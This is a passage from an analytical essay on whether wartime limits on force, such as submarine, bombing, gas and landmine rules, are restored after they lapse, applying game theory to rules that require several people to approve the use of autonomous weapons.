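A government that drops a force-approval rule during a war might restore it afterwards. If governments usually did so, pressure from a rival would be less worrying, because the rule would lapse for only a few years. The interwar limits provide a long record of such restorations, since governments have rebuilt each of them at least once.

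### The submarine rule after two world wars

The agreements of 1922, 1930 and 1936 were an attempt to restore the limit on submarine warfare that Germany had abandoned in 1917. At the London conference of 1930, the United States wanted to abolish submarines because they "revolted the conscience of the world", according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025). Less than twelve years later, American submarines were sinking Japanese merchant ships without warning.

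The negotiators had weakened the rule to win wide acceptance. Under the 1922 treaty, which never took effect, a captain who broke the rules would have faced trial "as if for an act of piracy", even if he had been following orders. The 1930 text kept the duties towards merchant crews but dropped the threat of trial.

A trial came anyway. In 1946 the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, where judges from four Allied powers tried Germany's leaders, ruled on how Dönitz had run the U-boat campaign. The judgment, which PHDN reproduces, covers four accusations:

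- **Attacks on armed British merchant ships:** the judges were not prepared to find him guilty, given the circumstances.
- **Attacks on neutral ships in declared war zones:** guilty. Governments knew about such zones from the First World War, and the Protocol of 1936 still made no exception for them.
- **Orders not to rescue survivors:** guilty. The defence argued that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges replied that a captain who could not rescue a crew had to let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope".
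- **Orders to kill survivors:** not proven, although his ambiguous orders deserved "the strongest censure".

The judges then declined to punish the breaches they had found. They cited Britain's order of May 1940 to sink ships in the Skagerrak. They also cited written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, confirming that his submarines had fought the same way. Dönitz received ten years in prison for other crimes.

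Otto Kranzbühler, the German naval lawyer who defended Dönitz, had the idea of getting evidence from Nimitz. In *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"*, Harbin describes how the American judge, Francis Biddle, insisted on sending Kranzbühler's questions to the admiral. Harbin, himself a US Navy lawyer, thinks the answers proved the rule impractical, and warns that keeping unrealistic rules may do more harm than good. The answers proved that the US Navy had not followed the rule, which doesn't quite prove the rule impractical, because a navy can ignore a rule that it could have obeyed at some military disadvantage. Harbin is right, though, that the judgment made the rule look unenforceable. A naval officer who read the judgment could reasonably conclude that a breach would go unpunished if the winning side had done the same.

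Governments kept the rule after 1945 but added exceptions to it, though the treaty language on rescue became stricter. Goodman (2020), in *The Ethics of War and the Law of the Sea*, compares the 1907 convention, which required a search for the shipwrecked "so far as military interests permit", with the 1949 Geneva Convention, which requires "all possible measures". The San Remo Manual, a non-binding restatement that legal and naval experts prepared in the 1990s, repeats the Protocol's duties towards passengers and crew.

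The US Navy's handbook for commanders repeats them too, but a submarine may report the survivors' position to someone else instead if rescuing them would endanger the submarine or interfere with its mission. The handbook also lists exceptions to the usual procedure, and several, such as those for ships that sail in convoy or help the enemy's military intelligence, resemble exceptions in the German orders of September 1939. The broadest covers ships that an enemy has integrated into its "war-sustaining" effort, if obeying the Protocol would put the submarine in imminent danger or stop it from completing its mission. That exception would probably have excused most of the American campaign against Japan.

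No navy has tested this version of the rule in a large war. The Lieber Institute counted only three submarine attacks between 1945 and early 2025, all on warships. Obeying the rule has become harder, because a nuclear submarine spends almost all its time submerged and its captain may have to identify a target by sound alone. Howard Levie, a legal scholar whom Harbin quotes, expected the belligerents in a third world war to find reasons not to apply the Protocol, but thought neutral pressure might make them comply in a smaller war. Germany's decisions in 1916 and 1917 fit both predictions.

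### Bombing, from 1949 to 1977

The Allies did not try any German leader for bombing cities. Telford Taylor, an American prosecutor at Nuremberg, later explained that both sides had bombed so ruthlessly that the trials left the subject out.

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 also left most bombing of cities unrestricted. The fourth was the first Geneva Convention devoted to civilians, but it mainly protected people in enemy hands, such as the inhabitants of occupied territory. It banned attacks on civilian hospitals and allowed states to agree on safety zones, but did not prohibit bombing the rest of a city. This emphasis was partly due to the delegates' recent memory of the German occupation of Europe. But Britain and the United States also did not want to limit bombing. They had just used it to win a war, and they were counting on atomic bombs to offset the larger Soviet army. When the Soviet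 delegation asked the conference to condemn atomic weapons, the majority refused to consider the proposal.

In 1956 the Red Cross drafted rules that would have forbidden air forces from attacking a district as a single target. The draft would also have banned weapons whose effects could escape their user's control. That ban plainly threatened nuclear weapons, and governments let the whole draft lapse.

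A conference that met in Geneva from 1974 to 1977 banned area bombing. Article 51 of the treaty it produced, Additional Protocol I, prohibits any bombardment that treats "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives in a city as one objective. Under that rule, Portal could not lawfully have made built-up areas the aiming points in 1942. The article also forbids reprisals against civilians. Delegates adopted it by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it, arguing that such complex rules would hamper a country defending itself against invasion.

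Unlike in 1949, many of the states at the conference were former colonies, more likely to be bombed than to bomb others. The richest air forces also had the laser-guided bombs used in the Vietnam War, so they no longer needed to flatten a district to hit a target in it. They gave up area bombing, which they now valued less, but kept what they still valued. Britain and the United States declared that the new rules did not apply to nuclear weapons, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

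Britain ratified the treaty in 1998 but reserved a right to retaliate if an enemy deliberately attacked its civilians. It would retaliate only after a formal warning and a decision "at the highest level of government". The reservation therefore set rules for approving the kind of retaliation the treaty was meant to prohibit.

The ban has not protected every city. Russia, a party to the treaty, destroyed much of Grozny in 1999 and 2000 and much of Mariupol in 2022. Russian officials generally say their forces attack only military targets, and outsiders still have trouble proving what a crew or gunner was aiming at.

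### Gas since 1945

Iraq began using mustard gas against Iran in 1983 and added the nerve agent tabun in 1984. United Nations investigators confirmed that gas had been used, and in 1986 the Security Council condemned Iraq by name. Iraq faced no serious penalty, and the United States continued to give it intelligence. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Iraqi Kurdish town of Halabja and killed several thousand people. Iran had no usable stock of gas when the attacks began, so Iraq, like Italy in Ethiopia and Japan in China, was attacking an enemy that could not retaliate with gas.

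The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, less than five years after Halabja. It went much further than the Geneva Protocol, forbidding members to make or keep chemical weapons, or to use them even in retaliation, which rules out the old no-first-use reservations. The convention also bans tear gas "as a method of warfare", settling a question that Japanese generals had tried to obscure after 1945. Members set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect stocks and factories. By July 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes.

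Iraq's gas attacks had made the danger obvious, but the end of the Cold War probably did more to bring about the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and the Soviet Union held most of the world's poison gas and no longer expected to fight each other. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush gave up the right to retaliate with gas, which the United States had previously wanted to keep. Iraq did not join the convention until 2009, after an invasion had removed Saddam Hussein.

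Syria tested the new system in August 2013, when its forces fired rockets filled with sarin into Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. After the United States threatened air strikes, Syria joined the convention under a deal that Russia helped to arrange. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but not everything it had. Investigators later found that its air force had dropped chlorine on several towns and used sarin again in 2017. American, British and French air strikes in 2017 and 2018 punished some of these attacks but did not remove the government that had ordered them. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, which gave inspectors their first real chance to find what it had hidden.

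In Ukraine the chemical agent at issue is mostly CS, a tear gas. In November 2024 the first inspection report, OPCW (2024), confirmed CS in a grenade from a Ukrainian trench and in the soil beside it. According to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, inspectors later found CS at three more sites but did not identify who had used it.

In November 2026, a Ukrainian investigation linked CS tear gas to Russian forces. It concerned a drone that dropped a grenade into a trench in September 2024. *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (Meduza, 2026) describes it as the first investigation to make that link. Russia denies using banned munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy called a key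 piece of evidence, a Telegram post, a fabrication, but that the OPCW found Ukraine had handled its evidence properly.

By its own count, Ukraine has faced more than 14,000 attacks with tear gas and other toxic chemicals since 2022, or about eight a day. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters report, says Western intelligence agencies found that Russian troops use the gas to drive soldiers out of trenches and then shoot them. American troops used CS, a tear gas, similarly in Vietnam, before the Chemical Weapons Convention clearly banned the practice. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War.

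The law on tear gas is now clear, but it seems to have restrained Russia very little. A formal finding about one grenade took more than two years, and 34 countries and the European Union responded with a statement asking Russia to stop. The ban still holds for deadlier chemicals, since neither side has used nerve agents or mustard gas on the battlefield on any scale that outsiders have detected. In Ukraine, Russia keeps breaking the ban with one of the mildest chemicals it covers, and each attack makes the breach only slightly worse.

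### Landmines, cluster munitions and merchant ships

States can also abandon a limit before they are at war. The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines, and members promised "never under any circumstances" to use or make them. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have now left it. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026 (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). All five are near Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines throughout its war in Ukraine. When the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended withdrawal in March 2025, they said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and their armies needed more freedom to choose weapons. Finland is now moving to make mines again (Newdick, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, 2026).

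This is an almost pure case of rival pressure, because Russia had not attacked any of the five and their governments acted on what they expected a war to require. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty. Either pride in having helped to create the treaty or its short border with Russia could explain the difference.

Ukraine, also a member, says it has "suspended" the treaty until the war ends. Canada, the UN and legal experts reply that the treaty does not allow this. A member can withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, the withdrawal takes effect only after the war. The clause was meant to hold states to their promise when it mattered most, and it also gives a government that fears war a good reason to leave while it is still at peace.

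Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of that total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The five withdrawals from the treaty can have contributed almost nothing to it, since the earliest took effect in late December. The withdrawals also have not undone the treaty's main achievement. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 162 states still belong.

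Lithuania had already left the treaty on cluster munitions in March 2025, the first state to do so. It gave much the same reason, that Russia was using these weapons and Lithuania could not risk going without them. Ukraine was also using them, including shells from the United States. Russia, Ukraine and the United States had never joined the treaty.

Merchant ships have also become targets again. From November 2023 the Houthi movement in Yemen attacked more than a hundred of them in and around the Red Sea and sank four. It said it was targeting ships linked to Israel because of the war in Gaza, but many of the ships had no clear link. In November 2025 Ukrainian naval drones damaged two empty tankers in the Black Sea on their way to load Russian oil. Ukraine argued that the oil paid for Russia's war, an argument close to the "war-sustaining" exception in the American handbook. The Protocol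 of 1936 addresses warships, "whether surface vessel or submarine", so it is poorly suited to missiles fired from the shore and small unmanned boats.

### Do such norms die?

Political scientists disagree about what to call this. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued in 2012 that the norm against unrestricted submarine warfare had died. In *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), they expect a norm to die when the states challenging it are stronger than its defenders, the norm is precise, and the wider setting is changing, because nobody can then reinterpret it to suit the new conditions. They expect a vague norm in a stable setting to survive in a narrower form.

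Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reject this view of the submarine rules and of three other norms said to have died, including the ban on torture. They argue that norms belong to larger structures of rules, which help them recover even from widespread violation. In their account, a norm may become obsolete, change, or be replaced by another, but they reserve the word "die" for norms that "cease to exist in any form".

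This dispute is partly about words. Almost any rule would pass the test Percy and Sandholtz set for survival, because hardly any rule disappears in every form. They are right that something of the submarine rule survived, because the judges of 1946 had a text to apply and navies still print it in their manuals. But that text did not protect the crews of 1942. Whether a rule will protect people during a war depends on compliance, which Percy and Sandholtz consider a poor measure of a norm's strength.

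Panke and Petersohn's point about precision fits the recent cases well. The Ottawa Treaty permits no reservations or exceptions, so Poland could not quietly reinterpret it and had to leave. The bombing limit of 1939 was vague, and airmen stretched it for two years without openly renouncing it, although wartime Europe was hardly a stable setting. Panke and Petersohn's condition about strength is less useful. The norm against using gas was fairly precise and the world was changing, but the norm survived 1945. Marshall may have been weaker than the people who opposed him, but the main evidence is that he did not get his way.

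Precision in an approval rule therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit. A government that finds a precise rule intolerable may repeal it, whereas it might have kept a vaguer rule and bent it. Open repeal still seems less dangerous, because legislators and officers can notice it while they can still object.

### What restoration needed

Victors restored the limits that suited them. Britain wanted submarines restricted after 1918 because it depended on imports. After 1945 the Allies condemned Dönitz's conduct of submarine warfare without giving up the freedom to do the same, and the two powers with the most bombers kept rules on bombing out of the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Governments that had suffered from a method wanted it limited again only if they did not expect to use it themselves.

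Changes in technology strengthened some restraints and weakened others. Accurate bombs made the 1977 rule easier to accept, while quieter and deeper submarines made the 1936 rule harder to obey. Views on mines also shifted, as Finland and Poland thought they could do without them until they saw trench warfare return in Ukraine.

Time without a major war gave diplomats the opportunity to restore restraints, but it explains little on its own. The ban on area bombing took more than thirty years, while the Chemical Weapons Convention took less than five after Halabja. Negotiators working on gas could build on an older treaty, and both superpowers had lost interest in using it. During a long peace, a rule can also look restored only because nobody has a reason to break it, as the submarine rule did in 1938.

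### Restoring a rule against the people it restrained

In all these cases, those who wanted the limit restored still had the power to ask for it. Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign killed thousands of sailors, but it did not give the German navy control over the British Parliament or the American Senate. When the war ended, other governments could negotiate, prosecute or refuse to sign a treaty.

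A force-approval rule could fail in a way that leaves nobody able to demand its return. If a government at war suspends the requirement for several approvers, the leader alone can then command large autonomous forces. He could use them to intimidate the legislature, the courts and rival officers, who might otherwise have insisted on restoring the rule. He would not restore it himself when the war ended, because he would now have domestic reasons to keep his freedom. The rule might even remain on paper without restraining him, much as the Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech but Stalin's great purge began within months.

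An ordinary restoration at home depends on leaders leaving office when their terms end, as the American ban on torture shows. *How Norms Die*, an article on torture and assassination, notes that norms can lie dormant and revive, and that President Obama prohibited cruel treatment of detainees in one of his first official acts in 2009. He could do so because President Bush had left office on schedule. Had abusing detainees somehow helped Bush stay in power, the ban would have been harder to restore.

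Safeguards suspended in wartime are sometimes restored. Britain was due to hold a general election by 1940, but Parliament postponed it one year at a time until July 1945. Japan had not yet surrendered when the election was held, and Churchill lost and resigned. He had shown no wish to cling to office, but he also could not have kept it by force, because his army was made up of millions of citizens who were voting themselves. A leader with obedient autonomous weapons would not face that obstacle.

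In Germany, by contrast, an emergency decree in February 1933 suspended civil liberties "until further notice" and stayed in force until the Allies conquered the country. The Allied victory eventually restored what Hitler had destroyed, but nobody could count on foreign conquest to do the same against a state with nuclear weapons.

The British method, in which a suspension expires unless someone renews it, protects an approval rule only if the people who vote on renewal are still independent. The law that let Hitler's government legislate without parliament, passed in March 1933, was due to expire after four years. By then only Nazis and their invited guests sat in parliament, and they renewed it. A suspension of an approval rule would therefore have to expire quickly, perhaps within a few weeks or months. Excluding forces based at home from any wartime suspension would also help, although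 a leader could bring other forces back from the front.

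## The theory of reciprocity, and why it fits approval rules badly

A leader who suspends an approval rule may never restore it, so it matters a great deal whether governments would keep the rule under pressure. Fear of retaliation did much to keep gas off the battlefield. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, gives exact conditions under which such fear produces restraint, and an approval rule meets few of them.

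### A limit between two enemies

Suppose two governments are at war and a limit forbids some weapon. In each round, say a month, each government either keeps the limit or breaks it. A government's payoff for the round depends on both choices:

- T, if it breaks the limit while the enemy keeps it
- R, if both keep it
- P, if both break it
- S, if it keeps the limit while the enemy breaks it

The usual assumption is that T > R > P > S, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If the two governments met only once, both would break the limit, because each does better by breaking it whatever the other does. Yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual breach.

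If two warring governments expect to meet again, each has to think about the other's response. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one. δ is low if the government is impatient or if the war may end before the next round.

Now suppose the enemy keeps the limit until it notices a breach and then breaks it for ever. Let k be the number of rounds in which a breach goes unanswered, so that k = 1 means the enemy responds in the very next round. A government that keeps the limit gets R every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A government that breaks it gets T for k rounds and P from then on, worth [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Restraint pays when the first total is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

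δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is what the government gains in each round that its breach goes unanswered, and the bottom is how much its payoff falls once the enemy responds.

With the illustrative values T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, which don't measure any real weapon, the fraction is 2/4. So δ must be at least 0.50 if the enemy responds in the next round, and at least about 0.87 if it takes five rounds to respond. The table also covers a slower response and a much weaker temptation.

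| Rounds before the enemy responds (k) | Lowest δ that sustains restraint if T = 5 | Lowest δ if T = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

If δ reflected only the chance that the war goes on, 0.50 would mean a war expected to last two rounds, and 0.87 one expected to last nearly eight. Slow detection therefore makes restraint much harder to sustain, but a weak temptation can offset this. The formula also suggests why the end of a war is dangerous. A government that expects to surrender next month has little to fear from retaliation the month after. Britain had roughly this worry when it thought Germany might use gas in its last weeks.

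Punishing a breach forever is fragile if governments make mistakes. If one round in fifty produced a false alarm, restraint would last only fifty rounds on average. A milder policy is to break the limit for two rounds and then return to it. With the same illustrative payoffs and an immediate response, this sustains restraint if δ is at least 0.62, so it requires somewhat more patience but allows recovery from an error. The IILJ draft of Morrow's book describes the same trade-off, in which a large response to an apparent breach may start a spiral that neither side wanted, while no response may lead the enemy to conclude that it can ignore its soldiers' crimes.

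The model takes the payoffs as given, so it cannot be used to answer Legro's challenge that governments often differ in whether they want a limit at all. That challenge is about where T and R come from.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

The enemy can only punish a breach if both sides agree on what counts as one. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asks how enemies reach such an agreement when they can barely talk. Each has to guess what limit the other expects, knowing that the other is guessing too. They tend to settle on a focal point, an option that stands out so plainly that each can expect the other to pick it.

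"No gas" stands out in this way. "Some gas" raises questions of how much, where and under what circumstances. Two armies might sensibly have allowed gas only against soldiers, or only for defenders, and Schelling accepts that some limit of this sort might have been more impartial. But neither army could have been confident that the other had the same limit in mind.

He concludes that unspoken limits have to differ from the alternatives in kind, because differences of degree are too hard to coordinate on. In Korea, a limit that ruled out all atomic bombs was easier to keep than a limit on their size would have been. In Indochina, the United States helped the French with material but not people. It could have added aircraft and still been understood to be holding back ground troops, but if it had sent a few ground troops, it could hardly have convinced others that no more would follow.

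Schelling gives another reason leaders may respect an arbitrary limit they dislike. If they break it, the war may widen before they find a new one that both sides recognise. This reason is weaker when there is an obvious next limit.

This is a problem for a rule that several people must approve force. Having a person decide instead of a machine is a difference in kind, but requiring three approvers instead of two is mostly a difference in degree, and nothing in the situation makes three the natural number. If rivals converge on any limit here, it will probably be that some human must decide, which would not stop that human from carrying out a coup.

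### Morrow's shared expectations

Morrow uses game theory to explain what a treaty adds. In the IILJ draft, he argues that a limit lasts only if keeping it is each side's best reply to what the other is doing, and both sides expect each other to keep it. He calls that shared expectation a "common conjecture" and treats international law as a written version of it.

The earlier example shows why expectations matter. Let S = 0 and δ = 0.6, with an immediate response. A government thinks its enemy will either start with restraint and punish any breach, or break the limit from the first day. Against the first kind of enemy, restraint is worth 7.5 and breach 6.5. Against the second, the government loses 1 by holding back in the first round. It should therefore start with restraint only if it thinks the first kind is at least as likely as the second. With δ = 0.9, a chance of about 6 per cent is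 enough. A public promise to respect a limit, if the enemy believes it, can therefore persuade the enemy to start with restraint when δ = 0.6, but is hardly needed when δ = 0.9.

*Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009) analyses three connected games, one of them between individual soldiers on the battlefield. If both soldiers respect the rule, each gets 0, and if both break it, each gets −1. A soldier who respects the rule while his opponent breaks it may do even worse. A soldier who breaks it alone gains something, minus a personal reluctance that varies from soldier to soldier. Suppose the soldier who alone respects the rule gets −1.2, the one who breaks it gains 0.2 before reluctance is subtracted, and reluctance is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Morrow's formula then gives three stable sets of expectations for the same two armies, in which about 28 per cent, about 72 per cent or all of the soldiers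 break the rule. In the two worse outcomes, most of the soldiers who break the rule do so only because they expect the enemy to.

Another game is between a government and its own soldiers. The government chooses how closely to watch them. In Morrow's model, it either watches closely enough to deter every violation or doesn't watch at all, depending on how many resources detection takes. Real armies fall somewhere in between, but the model shows why a government may sincerely accept a rule and still do nothing to enforce it.

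In the game between governments, a war is a series of battles. A government orders violations if the extra chance of winning the next battle, multiplied by the value of winning rather than losing it, is greater than the extra loss the violations would bring on itself. For instance, if breaking a rule adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning, and winning rather than losing is worth 30 per cent of everything at stake, the government will accept a loss of up to 3 per cent of the stakes. The value of a single battle rises as victory gets closer, so Morrow expects temptation to rise with it. This fits poorly with his finding that losers committed more violations, though the model mainly concerns who breaks a rule first.

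Considering both governments together, Morrow distinguishes three situations. If neither gains from violations, they need no agreement. If each gains from its own violations but loses more from the enemy's, the threat of retaliation can sustain an agreement. If one side gains from violations and the other is unwilling to retaliate in kind, no agreement is likely to last. A force-approval rule looks most like the third situation.

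### An approval rule in the same game

Gas harms enemy soldiers as soon as an army uses it. But when a government stops asking several people to approve its attacks, its enemy suffers only indirectly, if the attacks come faster or a machine attacks something by mistake. The enemy therefore has less reason to help preserve the approval rule, either by offering restraint of its own or by threatening to retaliate.

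A government can also cancel the rule in secret, so the enemy probably won't know. This makes k very large in the formula. At k = 20, the illustrative payoffs require a δ of 0.97, and if the enemy never notices, no δ below 1 is high enough.

Even if the enemy found out, it could answer in kind only by dropping its own approval rule, if it has one. A threat to do that isn't very convincing, because it would expose the enemy's own citizens and leaders to a greater danger of a coup, while the government it was punishing might suffer only from somewhat faster attacks. The enemy could retaliate in another way, such as building more weapons, but Morrow's data suggest that wartime retaliation seldom crosses from one issue to another.

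The enemy may even welcome the rule. If requiring approval slows a country's air defences by a few minutes, an attacking air force would want that country to keep the requirement. Each side in the gas example also wants the other to hold back, but it can threaten to end its own restraint if the other does not. The same threat is weak when the restraint is an approval rule.

Without reciprocity, a government that looks after its citizens' interests will keep the rule for as long as the benefit at home, mostly protection against a seizure of power, exceeds the military disadvantage. War can change that comparison very quickly. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the rule lowers the chance of a coup by half a percentage point a year but raises the chance of losing a major war by ten points. If the chance of such a war is 2 per cent a year, the rule adds only 0.2 points to the yearly risk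 of defeat, so a government that considers a coup and a defeat equally bad should keep it. Once the war begins, the rule adds the full ten points, and the same government would drop it even though its priorities had not changed.

Approval rules may also become a greater disadvantage while a country is still at peace. If rivals hand more decisions to machines, a ten-minute wait for approval that once made no difference could lose a battle. The disadvantage would probably grow most in air and missile defence, where minutes already matter, and least for forces stationed at home, which seldom have to act faster than a foreign enemy.

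Leaders also don't weigh the two sides as their citizens would. A president who has no thought of seizing power may see little benefit in protection against himself, but he takes the blame for a lost war, and for a president who does want to seize power, the protection is an obstacle.

### Shared fear of accidental war

One reply is that enemies have a common interest in avoiding accidental war. A drone that attacks the wrong ship could start a war that neither government wanted, so each has a reason to care how carefully the other controls its weapons.

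This reply can be extended to the case where both governments drop their approval rules. Both sides' weapons get faster, so neither gains much of an advantage, and the danger of accidents and coups rises in both countries. Each government would do best by dropping its rule alone, but both would be worse off if they both dropped their rules than if they both kept them, which is the prisoner's dilemma after all. An enemy can also respond without knowing what the other side's rule says, by watching how quickly that side reacts and speeding up its own forces to match.

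That response is a penalty of a sort, but a poorly targeted one, because reactions can also get faster through better radar or training, with every approver still in place. A government that kept the rule and improved its radar would face the same response as one that dropped the rule, so it would get little credit for keeping it.

Fear of accidents also supports some rules more than others. It is strongest where a single mistake could be catastrophic, above all with nuclear weapons, and it fades once two countries are fighting, because one more mistaken attack then changes less. One alert person with time to think may catch most errors. A second or third approver adds some safety against mistakes, but the main reason to have them is to prevent deliberate misuse, and a foreign rival has much less interest in that.

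### The statements of 2024 and 2026

In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records this commitment but describes no inspections and no penalty for breaking it.

The United States had already taken this position on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which, as Lamberth and Scharre note, included a statement on human control over nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* adds that an American security memorandum of October 2024 prohibited using AI to bypass existing launch procedures, and that China had resisted making a public declaration until Lima. This sequence is consistent with Schelling's argument that one side can sometimes settle a limit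 by announcing it, since an adversary who has heard the only proposal on offer may follow it without formally agreeing.

The Lima statement is weak evidence that reciprocity works, though, because neither country seems to have given anything up. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the agreement did not come from concern that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). If T is no greater than R, the formula holds for any δ and any k, and governments will keep the limit whether or not anyone is watching. The statement may still have been useful. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) credits it with reducing concern that major powers might automate launch decisions, and with showing that they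 could agree on the subject at all. In Morrow's terms, it made a shared expectation public when governments still had little to give up by keeping to it.

Presidents Trump and Xi have since gone further, at least in words. After they met in Washington in September 2026, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they would open a line of communication on AI safety. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced that they had agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect this.

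Bessent's account contains the kind of ambiguity Schelling warned about. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a missile defence battery, but the second might not. "Major" is a matter of degree, so two armies could easily draw the line in different places. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

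A serious version of this statement would be a better test because, unlike the Lima statement, it would require both armies to give something up. But neither statement requires more than one person to make the decision. A president who ordered a nuclear strike alone, against all advice, would clearly be exercising human control.

Some governments may also prefer not to reassure their rivals. Schelling observed that the Soviet Union might refuse to discuss limits on a future war because American leaders would hesitate to start one they could not limit. A weak country today might similarly want to convince a stronger enemy that its missiles will launch on a machine's warning.

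### Inspection

If k is too large, inspectors could try to reduce it. An army can change its software as soon as they leave, so Lamberth and Scharre suggest building the permitted code into hardware that nobody can rewrite. They also hope that future methods will let inspectors check what a program does without reading its secrets.

Such methods might one day prove that a drone will not fire until it receives three valid digital signatures, but not that three different people hold the keys. A leader might keep all three himself, or give them to officers who would never refuse him. To detect that, foreign inspectors would have to know how the approvers got their jobs and whether they had ever said no. No major power is likely to show a rival those records.

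Inspection also helps an enemy plan an attack. Lamberth and Scharre cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that the openness needed to prove compliance can reveal weaknesses to exploit in war. The weakness is especially clear with an approval rule, because an enemy that knows who the approvers are and how orders reach them knows whom to kill and which communications to jam.

Allies are better placed than enemies to ask for this kind of openness, because they may share headquarters and bases, are less likely to misuse a list of approvers, and can withhold help from a government that abandons its rules. In *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (Lieber Institute, 2025), the political scientist Bryan Peeler distinguishes specific reciprocity, an immediate exchange between two parties, from diffuse reciprocity, in which a state expects good conduct to earn it support and legitimacy over time,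 not necessarily from the enemy. An approval rule could earn some of that support and legitimacy, but it is doubtful that this would be enough in a desperate war, because allies in the same war would also want the fastest possible defences.

### Enforcement at home

Courts, legislatures and officers can hold a government to its rules even without a foreign enemy to enforce them. Lamberth and Scharre write that institutions in democracies can create some "stickiness", which makes a government more likely to keep obeying a treaty after its opponent breaks it. But they also quote Morrow's conclusion, from his study of actual wars, that "Unilateral restraint is rare." An approval rule that only one side has would need a lot of this stickiness.

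Domestic enforcers can detect violations better than a rival could. An officer whose signature is required knows, as soon as he hears of an attack, whether it took place without his approval. He can tell a legislative committee, which can cut off money or begin to remove the leader. Judges could rule the order unlawful. In the formula, k might be 1, and the people who respond are the ones the rule protects.

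But these institutions have no higher power behind them. In the IILJ draft, Morrow argues that domestic politics is as much an anarchy as international politics, since people can rely only on one another to enforce the rules. His example is President Nixon, who faced removal from office in the summer of 1974 and could have ordered the 82nd Airborne Division to fly to Washington and arrest Congress. Morrow thinks its commander would almost certainly have refused, and giving an order that everybody expected others to disobey would have been pointless.

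A division of machines that obeyed the president would have removed that obstacle. An approval rule tries to put people back in that commander's position, but there would be far fewer of them, and a leader could choose, threaten or replace them one at a time.

Punishment after the event also works badly against a coup. The repeated game assumes that the injured side can still respond in the next round, but after a successful coup it can't impose the threatened punishment, P. The approvers would need to block the order before the weapons moved, using a check built into the weapons and keys held by people the leader could not dismiss on the same day.

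Even then, the approvers might agree to give up the rule. In a war that is going badly, they would hear the same warnings about the enemy's speed as the leader, often from the same officers. Someone independent would need to be able to test those warnings, for example by running exercises with and without the approval step to measure how many minutes it adds.

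## Experiments on how people respond to a rival's conduct

How people react to news about an enemy partly determines whether officers and legislators would test a warning about the enemy's speed or simply accept it. Unlike historians, researchers running an experiment can describe the same war to everyone, change only what the enemy does, and randomly assign each person a version to read. If the answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the enemy's conduct caused the difference.

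### Public support for the laws of war

In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, the legal scholar Adam Chilton examines whether public opinion can push a democracy to obey the laws of war. His survey experiment gave "qualified support" to the idea that democracies comply when they expect the other side to do so too.

He had tried a related design in a conference poster, *Using Experiments to Study the Influence of International Law*. Americans read that rebels attacking an ally's capital had taken shelter in civilians' homes after American aircraft bombed them. Some respondents read nothing about the law. Others read that failing to distinguish civilians from fighters violated international norms, treaties the United States had signed, or norms whose treaties it had not ratified. In the scenario, the president then either stopped the bombing, and the ally's government fell, or continued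 it and saved the ally. Respondents rated the president's decision on a seven-point scale.

This design isolates the effect of a legal commitment well, but it can't measure reciprocity because the rebels behave the same way in every version.

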